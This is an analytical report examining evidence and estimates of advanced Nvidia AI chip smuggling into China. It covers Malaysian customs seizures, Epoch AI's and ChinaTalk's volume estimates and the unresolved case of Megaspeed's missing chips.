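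These contracts are good evidence that state institutions can still obtain the chips, but they do not show when the chips entered China. One contract was for four A100s, which Nvidia could sell to China freely until October 2022. Another document listed two A800s, a variant that remained legal to export until November 2023. The chips in either case could have come from old stock. The A800 document was also only a tender from Shanghai Maritime University, which had not yet awarded the contract.

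The 50 shipments are worth 0.4% of the $3.2 billion mirror gap, largely because the two methods identify cases differently. C4ADS counts only chips that a document explicitly mentions. If a smuggler writes "computer components" on the form, C4ADS leaves out the shipment, but the shipment can still widen the mirror gap if the Chinese importer declares a server. Shipping databases also cover some countries and kinds of transport better than others. Private Chinese companies, which probably buy far more chips than universities do, don't have to publish their contracts. C4ADS thinks its totals are almost certainly too low.

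The mirror gap, however, may be too high, since it covers every server under the code. The 50 shipments are also not a subset of it, because Juniewicz compares only Malaysia and China, while C4ADS includes chips that went through Vietnam and India, and some that went to Hong Kong, which keeps its own trade statistics. Dividing the smaller figure by the larger one therefore does not give a detection rate.

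### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 5 June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The paperwork described them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit stop, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Officials valued the servers at RM52.9 million and said they were bound for another Asian country.

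On 15 October officers found 30 more servers in the free trade zone. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) gives their value as RM49.5 million. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that this time the servers were declared as electric components. Officials believe that one syndicate was behind both shipments and several other smuggling attempts. They have not named the country of origin or the destination in either case, so China is a plausible but unconfirmed destination.

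At October's exchange rate, the June servers were worth about $180,000 each and the October servers about $400,000. The June value is close to the price of a server with eight H100s, and the October value is higher than the price of one with eight B200s. The October load may therefore have contained newer chips, but customs has not named the models.

Together the two loads were worth about $25 million, nearly twice the combined value of the 50 shipments that C4ADS found over three years. A search of shipping records for the names of Nvidia's chips would have missed both loads, because their declared descriptions did not include those names.

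The mirror gap between Malaysia and China might not include the servers either. Goods in transit need not appear in Malaysia's export figures, and if the servers were made in Taiwan and went on to China, the Chinese record would list Taiwan as their origin. The $3.2 billion gap may therefore include little of the type of smuggling that Malaysian officers have intercepted.

The seizures are a poor measure of the total volume. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, nine times as many as officers found in the two loads.

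An export form can name the correct destination and still not show where the hardware ends up. In late November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai*, 2026). If that is right, an export form naming Malaysia would have been correct when Gigabyte filled it in, because the server was diverted afterwards.

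### The Sharetronic invoices

A document can also identify a server's exact model without identifying its chips. In May and June 2025, Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, invoiced a subsidiary in Shenzhen for 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers. The invoices total $92 million, nearly seven times the combined value of all 50 C4ADS shipments. Bloomberg found them in Chinese tax records, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* compares the server models with their makers' specifications.

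The Supermicro model holds eight H100s or H200s. The Dell model can take either of those, the weaker H20, or chips from AMD or Intel. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so each counts as 1 H100e. If every server was full and all the chips were Nvidia's, the capacity works out as follows:

| Servers | Possible chips | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
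| 276 Supermicro | H100 or H200 | 2,208 | 2,208 |
| 32 Dell | H100, H200 or H20 | 256 | 38 to 256 |
| Total | | 2,464 | 2,246 to 2,464 |

Not knowing which chips the servers contained changes the estimate of computing power here by less than a tenth, because most of the servers were the Supermicro model. It matters more for whether the servers entered China lawfully. All the possible chips needed a US licence for China by the date of the invoices, but a Dell server with H20s could have entered lawfully before April 2025. Old stock is a much less likely explanation for H100s and H200s because, as Tom's Hardware points out, the US had restricted chips of that class before Supermicro and Dell first shipped these models.

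The average price of about $299,000 per server is consistent with the grey market. It is 1.5 times the $200,000 that a server maker would charge for a server with eight H100s, and that mark-up is at the low end of the usual range for resale. But a parent company has some freedom in what it charges its own subsidiary, so the match is only weak support. Because the sale took place within one corporate group, a researcher who finds the invoice for Sharetronic's original purchase and adds it to these two invoices will count the same servers twice.

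Sharetronic says it obtained all its servers through legal channels and has no business relationship with Supermicro. Dell says it has no record of the alleged sales. The invoices do not show who supplied Sharetronic or which countries the servers passed through, so the $92 million cannot be assigned to Malaysia, Singapore or any other route.

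## How many chips have been smuggled into China?

Customs entries, tenders and invoices cover only shipments that left a trail, so researchers also have to estimate undetected smuggling to reach a total. The most detailed estimate, an April 2026 study by Epoch AI, puts smuggling up to the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, or about 466,000 chips. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and it is wide mainly because nobody has measured the detection rate.

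Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. To estimate diversion, it starts with known cases of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain outside China, then adjusts for false reports and undetected smuggling. To estimate resales, it multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the sales per seller. The two totals should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip must be both diverted and sold. If a Chinese company smuggles chips through its own shell company, Epoch counts the transfer from the shell to the parent as the sale.

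### Twelve known cases

The diversion-side estimate is based on twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 that Epoch AI compiled from indictments and news investigations, excluding attempts known to have failed. The totals below are Epoch's own and differ slightly from the sum of the rounded rows.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
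| Aperia, a Singapore cloud company | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4% |
| Nine others | 18,600 | 18,300 | 6% |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e, or 89%. Their share of the chip count is lower, at 83%, because many of their chips are powerful B200s. The smallest case on the list involves a student with six chips.

Courts have tested little of this evidence, and Epoch AI ties only one entry, for 1,776 H100s, to a plea deal. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. They also allege that most of the $2.5 billion of servers the front company ordered went there, so Epoch counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker. It consists of reporting that Nvidia could not find 50,000 chips in the company's data centres, and Epoch counts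 anywhere from none to all of them. To allow for inaccurate reports in general, Epoch then keeps 80% of the total in the median case, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%.

### Dividing by the detection rate

If a quarter of all smuggled chips have been discovered, the true total is four times the known one. A calculation with single values instead of ranges shows how much the estimate depends on this rate. At the midpoints of Epoch's ranges, Supermicro accounts for 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 55,500. The other ten cases add 30,000. Keeping 80% of the sum leaves 153,000 H100e.

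The table shows that figure divided by three detection rates, then the same calculation without one or both of the big cases. All figures are in H100e.

| Cases counted | After discounts | 10% detected | 25% detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 153,000 | 1,530,000 | 612,000 | 191,000 |
| Without Megaspeed | 109,000 | 1,086,000 | 434,000 | 136,000 |
| Without Supermicro | 68,000 | 684,000 | 274,000 | 86,000 |
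| Without either | 24,000 | 240,000 | 96,000 | 30,000 |

The top row covers nearly the same range as Epoch AI's full diversion estimate, which has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's median is lower than the 612,000 here, which suggests its simulation discounts the known cases more heavily than these midpoints do.

Epoch's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The footnote probably describes the model that Epoch ran. Epoch uses lognormal distributions elsewhere in the model, and the median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. That gives 24.5% for the footnote's interval, but 28% for the main text's. The discrepancy matters mainly for the low end of the estimate, where the simplified total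 is 255,000 H100e at 60% detection, compared with 191,000 at 80%.

The Megaspeed case may not belong in the estimate, because Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of the company's chips (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). If none of them went to China, the middle figure falls by 29%. Removing the Supermicro case cuts it by more than half. If both are removed, the remaining ten cases would support an estimate of only about 100,000 H100e at the same detection rate.

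A scheme that buys tens of thousands of chips is probably easier to notice than a dealer who moves a few dozen, so using one detection rate for every case probably also overstates the large schemes. At 25% detection, the calculation adds three undetected chips for each one in the Supermicro case, as if there were three more schemes of that size. If investigators instead detect 80% of the volume in large schemes and 10% in small ones, the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases imply 161,000 H100e and the other ten cases imply 240,000. The total is then about 400,000, a third less than with a uniform 25%.

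A new allegation raises the same difficulty. Grunewald cites a report by The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than in all the cases on Epoch's list combined, although an unknown number may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If each chip counts as one H100e and the same 80% accuracy and 25% detection rates apply, the allegation would add 768,000 H100e to the total. But these chips may be among the undetected ones Epoch already allowed for, in which case the detection rate should rise and the total should stay the same.

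### Is a quarter a reasonable guess?

Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on estimated rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier deals through the records, and so count chips they never intercepted. Reporters can also find leads in China's open resale market.

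The rate for chips may be lower because a smuggler's front company in a third country may not file tax returns that authorities can audit or publish accounts, as other companies do, and few officials are there to check. Grunewald and Fist (2025) report in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that one US export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit American investigations inside China. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million for enforcement in 2024.

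The comparison may also mix two kinds of detection rate, the share of offenders who get caught and the share of the volume that is detected. The model requires the second. If large schemes are easier to catch, the rate by volume will be higher than the rate by number of cases.

Other investigations of smuggling in 2025 may also still be secret, since BIS put a hold on Supermicro shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public. The detection rate for that year will rise as cases emerge. A quarter is a defensible guess for the rate, but the analogies are too loose to rule out 10% or 50%.

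### Counting the sellers in China

Estimates based on resale do not require guessing the detection rate, but they do require other guesses. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors of banned chips and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and spoke to 11. Grunewald and Fist used such reports to estimate a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers, roughly half to double the *Journal*'s count. They assumed that the average seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

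Epoch AI uses the same ranges for 2024. If both follow lognormal distributions, the medians are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year per seller, or about 117,000 chips a year. Epoch also believes that sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and that companies import the rest themselves. Dividing by 0.82 brings the total to about 143,000.

The sales figure is the weakest part of this calculation. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected imply average sales of only about 200 chips per seller a year. At that rate, 70 sellers would move 14,000 chips, a tenth of the final estimate. They allow for much higher sales because journalists found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Larger traders may also avoid publicity. Allowing for higher sales is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend mostly on a few big traders whose number and turnover nobody knows.

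Epoch AI's simulation gives each seller its own sales figure, then moves all the figures up or down together to represent a good or bad year for the market. Giving every seller the same figure would make the total vary too widely from run to run. Picking each figure independently would make the range too narrow, because high and low values would cancel out.

For 2025, Epoch widens the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because fewer reports counted them. It also allows for larger sales during the H20 ban from April to July. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers brought in over $1 billion of chips in that period, which Epoch converts into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for nearly $400 million, or around 9,600 chips at the same average price. Selling that many in about three months is equivalent to more than 38,000 a year, so the old ceiling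 of 12,000 was too low for the biggest traders.

Dealers also sell to one another. A chip that passes through three of them creates three sales, and Epoch does not mention subtracting the repeats, so the resale figure could be too high even if the number of sellers and their average sales are right.

As a separate check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online platforms and found 132 advertisements for controlled chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. On one platform, Baidu Tieba, the listings that stated the seller's stock averaged 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying these averages to all 132 listings gives 68,400 chips in servers and 30,000 in cards, a total of 98,400, which is the basis for the paper's figure of around 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024.

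That figure deserves little weight. Some listings were probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and several sellers may have advertised the same chips. Stock on one date also doesn't measure sales over a year. Grunewald and Fist themselves treat the survey mainly as evidence that a market exists.

### From two estimates to one

Epoch AI combines its guesses by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, using the range and likelihoods the researchers chose, then calculates a total and repeats the process many times. The median is the middle total, and the 90% interval is the range left after removing the lowest and highest 5% of totals.

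Suppose one run counts 60% of the Supermicro chips, 20% of the Megaspeed chips and all the other cases, with 85% accurate reporting and 40% detection. The total is 291,000 H100e. Another run might count 90% of the Supermicro chips and 80% of the Megaspeed chips, with 75% accurate reporting and 15% detection, and give a total of 1.23 million. Thousands of runs show which totals are common under the researchers' assumptions, but they don't make those assumptions more accurate.

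The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. In each run, Epoch takes a weighted average of the resale and diversion estimates, giving more weight to diversion because more concrete cases support it.

Epoch gives more weight to the diversion estimate, but the blended median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure. Averaging the two medians with more weight on diversion would give less than 615,000, so at least 45,000 H100e of the final figure comes from the way Epoch combines the runs. Epoch acknowledges that both estimates occasionally produce very large totals, which pull up the averages.

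Averaging also narrows the interval. If a run gives 291,000 on the diversion side and 900,000 on the resale side, the average is about 600,000, which hides the very low result. The blended interval therefore starts at 290,000, although both sides allow lower totals. Averaging suits two independent measurements whose errors tend to cancel out. If the question is which of two models is right, each run could instead use one side picked at random. The interval would then start between 180,000 and 230,000 and end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million.

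The agreement between the two sides only weakly supports the assumed detection rate. Dividing the 153,000 H100e from the simplified calculation by the resale median gives an implied detection rate of 22%, close to Epoch's assumption, but the implied rate ranges from 7% to 67% across the resale interval.

Some of the same chips appear on both sides. Three brokers' orders, totalling 9,200 chips, are on both lists, and the *Financial Times* may have seen servers that came through the alleged Supermicro scheme. Epoch does not count these chips twice, because it averages the two sides instead of adding them. Chips could still be counted twice within the diversion list if the brokers bought from one of the larger schemes, but removing all three brokers' orders would lower the known total by only 3%.

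### The estimates by year

The other two estimates cover different years. Grunewald and Fist published a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added a simulation for 2025 in its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The table uses Epoch's versions of these figures, with 90% intervals in brackets and k for thousands.

| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
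|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136k (17k–772k) | 103k (13k–599k) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169k (66k–440k) | 159k (64k–419k) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216k (123k–388k) | 312k (176k–565k) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280k (110k–751k) | 480k (189k–1,289k) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk, using the CNAS figure for 2024 | 378k (191k–1,012k) | 452k (194k–1,345k) |
| Both years | Epoch AI | 466k (211k–1,086k) | 663k (294k–1,593k) |

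Epoch's higher totals reflect both more chips and newer ones. For 2024, it assumes that 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS model, with older A100s making up the rest. For 2025, it assumes that about half were B200s or similar, which gives an average of 1.7 H100e per chip, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.4. With ChinaTalk's average, Epoch's 2025 figure would have been 404,000 H100e, so the larger chip count explains a little over half of the gap between the two estimates, and the higher average per chip explains the rest.

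ChinaTalk's cumulative figure of 452,000 also counts all 140,000 chips in the 2024 estimate as H100-class, although about a third of them were A100s in the CNAS model. Epoch converts the 2024 estimate to 103,000 H100e, which would lower the total to 415,000. ChinaTalk calculated its cumulative 90% interval by separately adding the two years' lower bounds and their upper bounds. This makes the interval too wide unless the errors in the two years are perfectly correlated.

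The 2024 interval is wide partly because Grunewald and Fist considered a second smuggling route, in which between one and ten cloud companies act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40% to 99% of them to China. At the top of those ranges, the fronts would supply nearly a million chips. They gave only a 20% chance that smugglers used this route alongside ordinary dealers in 2024, so it affects the upper tail much more than the median.

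Grunewald and Fist are inconsistent about how sure they are. They write in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and in another that a total that high is more likely than not. Only the weaker statement fits their model, which allows for as few as 10,000 or 20,000. They also concede that they looked more for ways smuggling could succeed than for ways it could fail, which would push the estimate up.

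Epoch divides its 2024 total among the quarters in line with H100 production a quarter earlier. The rise from 18% of the total in the first quarter to 33% in the last therefore comes from an assumption about supply and is not further evidence of how many chips were smuggled.

### Three estimates that share their evidence

ChinaTalk must have published its estimate in March or April 2026, not in April 2025, the date on Epoch AI's page. The article covers all of 2025 and takes account of the Supermicro charges, which prosecutors brought in March 2026. Epoch cited it on 29 April 2026.

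Both groups estimated the 2025 total in retrospect, with access to much the same news. Their similar results are therefore less impressive than if one estimate had dated from April 2025, when it would have been a forecast for most of the year. ChinaTalk says that its median for the year was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro indictment became public and 312,000 afterwards, an increase of 30% from one case.

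The three estimates also use overlapping methods. ChinaTalk takes its whole 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist and uses a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch uses Grunewald and Fist's seller model for the resale part of its estimate, and thanks both of them and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, for comments. All three estimates rely on many of the same newspaper investigations. If the reporters overestimated the market, all three totals are probably too high.

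The diversion side of Epoch's estimate adds the most new evidence because it uses indictments that came after the CNAS paper. Juniewicz's gap between the trade Malaysia and China each report is even more independent because it comes from customs data, but it covers only one route.

Nanos and colleagues gave a much higher figure in December 2026, writing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers need over 100 megawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would be up to fifteen such batches, or 1.2 million chips, which is above the top of Epoch's interval. Nearly a year of additional smuggling may explain some of the difference. The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own commercial data, whereas the CNAS and ChinaTalk researchers published their code, so anyone can change the inputs.

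### What researchers expected in 2023

Early projections were far lower. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected hundreds of chips to be smuggled in 2023. They projected 5,500 for 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000 and about a 20% chance of more than 25,000. This projection applied only if China-linked actors set out to smuggle on a large scale and governments took no new measures to stop them.

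Both later median estimates for 2025, 216,000 and 280,000 chips, are above the top of that interval. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025 would alone hold about 16,000 chips, three times the projection for the whole year.

Grunewald and Aird's 2023 report described two methods of smuggling, through many small shell companies or through a few cloud companies acting as fronts, and Grunewald and Fist built their 2025 model around the same two. In a separate paper in October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was eleven times as high. Most of the reporting on large orders appeared between the two estimates, so the increase reflects new evidence, but it also shows how much experienced researchers'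 estimates can change.

### A third of China's capacity and 3% of the world's

Epoch AI says the nearly 300,000 H100e in known smuggling cases equal a quarter of the capacity that China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic capacity of about 1.2 million H100e. ChinaTalk's figure for that capacity is 1.36 million H100e, made up of 460,000 in legal imports and 904,000 in domestic chips. The table shows smuggled chips as a share of all capacity physically in China at the end of 2025.

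| Estimate | Smuggled H100e | Legal and domestic H100e | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 290,000 | 1.2 million | 19% |
| Epoch AI, median | 660,000 | 1.2 million | 35% |
| Epoch AI, high end | 1.6 million | 1.2 million | 57% |
| ChinaTalk, median | 452,000 | 1.36 million | 25% |

If the total also includes chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad, the smuggled share falls to 16% on ChinaTalk's figures, which put all Chinese capacity at 2.8 million H100e. A day later, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI companies need, and reached nearly the same total. This agreement is only weak evidence for the smuggling figure, because ChinaTalk's range for rented chips alone is 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. The smuggled amount could be zero or twice ChinaTalk's estimate, and a different number of rented chips within that range would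 still give the same total.

Grunewald and Fist instead measure smuggled chips as a share of the capacity that China acquired in 2024. Their median estimates are much lower, at 10% of training capacity and 6% of inference capacity. The inference share is smaller because China also imported around a million H20s that year, which added mostly inference capacity.

Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China equals about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, similar to what the American laboratory xAI had at the time. The world total is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100e from it to correct an error, which is more than its median estimate for all smuggling into China. Global capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, the same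 smuggled chips would be about 1% of the total by December 2026.

Nvidia has dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That roughly fits Epoch's figure of 3% of the world's chips, but the same chips would make up about a third of the capacity inside China. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them, so it is less certain how much work the chips can do there.

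## What happened to the chips that Megaspeed bought?

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, accounts for 39% of the computing capacity on Epoch AI's list of known smuggling cases, but nobody has proved that it smuggled any chips. The company won Nvidia's approval within four days of its founding in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion. Epoch counts up to 50,000 of them as missing, which implies that Nvidia's staff catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

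US officials want to know whether Megaspeed sent chips to China without a licence, and whether it is really a Chinese company. If its ultimate parent is in China, Megaspeed needed a licence even to buy the chips, and the sales were unlawful even if every chip is still in Malaysia.

### The same $4.6 billion over three periods

In December 2025, Bloomberg calculated the import total from customs records compiled by Big Trade Data, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Two other organisations, C4ADS and Culper Research, give the same total for different periods. Culper has shorted Nvidia's shares, so it profits if they fall. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp* reproduces Culper's summary.

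| Source | Importer | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, relayed by Cryptopolitan | Megaspeed | 2023 to November 2025 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs records |
| C4ADS | Megaspeed | 2022 to 2025 | Credits Bloomberg and the *New York Times* |
| Culper, reproduced by Hedge Fund Alpha | Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary | December 2024 to January 2026 | Trade records |

The C4ADS figure restates press reports, and starting in 2022 adds nothing because Megaspeed did not yet exist under that name. The *Times* had published a lower figure, finding that Megaspeed had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

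Culper's figure, calculated separately, leaves out Megaspeed's other importers and everything before December 2024, but runs two months later than Bloomberg's. The totals can still be close because Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, which both figures cover. The two figures therefore largely cover the same servers, and adding them would count most of those servers twice. Bloomberg's figure is the one to compare with Nvidia's inventory because it comes with a chip count.

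### More Blackwells may be missing than the total suggests

More than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, or over 68,000. Yet Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to inventory details that Nvidia shared with US officials. If "a few thousand" means 5,000, the reported figures fit together like this:

| | Blackwell | Older models | Total |
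|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | More than 68,000 | Fewer than 68,000 | 136,000 |
| Catalogued | 5,000 | 81,000 | 86,000 |
| Difference | More than 63,000 missing | More than 13,000 extra | 50,000 missing |

Megaspeed cannot have had 13,000 more older chips than it acquired, so the two counts must cover different hardware. The customs total is a minimum, and Megaspeed may have bought some older chips from importers already in Malaysia. The count of 86,000 and the sighting of a few thousand Blackwells may also come from different visits or sites. If "more than half" refers to value, the import figure could be as low as 61,000 Blackwells at $37,500 each, which would reduce the surplus of older chips to about 6,000.

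The amount of computing power unaccounted for depends on the mix of chips. Epoch lists the 50,000 chips as 111,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). If 63,000 Blackwells are missing, they come to about 158,000 H100e, 42% more than Epoch's figure.

### Crates, late deliveries and double counting

The planned US cap on Malaysia's purchases gave Megaspeed a good reason to buy more chips than it could install. It bought most of its 136,000 chips in six weeks, or more than 1,600 a day, and few data centres could connect them that fast. 50,000 chips need about 60 megawatts at the power consumption Grunewald estimates for the Supermicro servers.

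Megaspeed had left purchased chips uninstalled before. In late 2024, US inspectors found controlled chips still in their crates at a Malaysian data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the *Times* investigation. Those crates arrived before the spring rush, so they did not contain the missing Blackwells. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing.

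Storage becomes a less convincing explanation the longer the chips sit unused. At the average import price of about $33,800 a chip, 50,000 chips cost $1.7 billion. If they lose their value evenly over five years, they lose $170 million every six months. Most of the Blackwell chips had been in the region for more than six months by December 2025, and Megaspeed had a large tenant, the Chinese internet company Alibaba.

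Some chips may have arrived after Nvidia's staff did their count. Customs recorded another batch of Blackwells in November 2025, but the reports do not give the dates of Nvidia's visits. The average price suggests that about 70% of the imports, or 96,000 chips, were Blackwells. Since most of these had arrived by early summer, fewer than 48,000 can have come later. Late deliveries could explain much of the gap, but they could explain all of it only if Nvidia counted before the spring rush ended.

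Chips could also appear to be missing if someone counted each Blackwell chip as two, because it contains two large pieces of silicon, but the prices make this unlikely. With that error, half of the 136,000 would be half-Blackwells worth $18,750 each. If the rest were H100s at $25,000, the total would be about $3.0 billion, far below the reported $4.6 billion.

Double counting of whole servers is more plausible. Bloomberg's total combines Malaysian and Indonesian records, so a server that Megaspeed moved from one country to the other would appear as an import in both unless the researchers removed the duplicate. Double counting would explain the whole gap only if 50,000 chips, or 6,250 eight-chip servers, were counted twice. Matching serial numbers would show how many servers were imported twice.

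### Sites that Nvidia may not have seen

The list of data centres that Nvidia described to Washington differs from the one Megaspeed gives publicly. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that US officials noticed that Megaspeed's imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. Some of the missing chips could be running at a Malaysian or Indonesian site that one of the lists omits. If so, Megaspeed misinformed somebody but may not have broken the export controls.

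A current Megaspeed employee told Culper that Megaspeed is one of the most important customers of YTL AI Cloud and that the companies conceal the relationship. YTL AI Cloud opened a $4.3 billion data centre in Johor in October 2025, but YTL may own the servers there, so the employee's claim does not establish where any of Megaspeed's own chips are.

Culper also believes that Novagate is an offshoot of Megaspeed. The two companies' websites are nearly identical, and a Novagate director shares an address with Megaspeed's headquarters. Novagate set up its Malaysian subsidiary on 11 April 2025, two days after the US told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence. Culper's trade records show that Giga Computing, the server business of the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, exported over $500 million of servers to Speedmatrix and Novagate. Megaspeed could have moved some of its missing chips to Novagate.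 But chips in servers that went straight to Novagate were probably never among the 136,000, so they would be additional chips to trace.

The most suggestive document is a presentation that Megaspeed gave investors in 2024. On one slide, in Mandarin, Megaspeed said that the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner "has been built in a specific area", without naming the area. Investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding that had advertised jobs working on restricted Nvidia chips near a Shanghai site. This is a reason to inspect the site, but it does not show that Megaspeed's chips are there, because Megaspeed could have exaggerated to investors and the affiliate could have bought chips from someone else.

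### One rack in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg found Nvidia hardware listed at that site, the Yangtze River Delta Project. Loan filings placed a rack with 72 of the newest Blackwell chips there, and a public warranty database linked the rack's serial number to Gigabyte. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). A second company listed another Blackwell server at the same address.

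Gigabyte says it shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, as a sample and with an export licence. It has not named the customer, published the licence or explained how a machine weighing over 1.5 tons then got to Shanghai. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed shipped Nvidia equipment to the site. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

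If Gigabyte's account is right, the rack's Blackwell chips were exported to Malaysia and then reached a Chinese data centre with links to Megaspeed. But the rack holds only 72 chips, and it would take nearly 700 such racks to close the gap. Its date also doesn't fit well, because Megaspeed bought most of its chips in the spring of 2025. The loan is over four times the price of each rack in the Indosat deal, so the bank may have accepted other hardware as security too.

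The more sweeping allegations have less evidence behind them. Bridge Data Centres, a Malaysian operator owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Bridge gave no reason. One unnamed source told Culper that Megaspeed had installed "dummy servers" there and diverted the real ones. If that is true, an inspector who counted cabinets without opening them would have overstated the inventory, and the real gap would be larger than 50,000.

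The Information reported that a Megaspeed executive helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is about 104,000 more than Megaspeed's entire recorded imports, so the figure cannot cover only the missing chips. Either other companies imported most of the chips, or the customs records that Bloomberg used are far from complete.

### Could Nvidia's inspections have missed 50,000 chips?

In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said that it had identified "substantially" all the products and would visit again. If "substantially" means 95%, Nvidia had not identified 6,800 chips, worth about $230 million.

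Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in a November 2025 interview that Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion". Whether sampling can detect missing chips depends on how inspectors choose the sample. If they check only the servers they find in a data centre, the sample cannot include a missing one. They could instead pick chips at random from the list of those shipped and ask to see them. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were missing, a random sample of ten would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Huang did not say in that statement which method Nvidia used.

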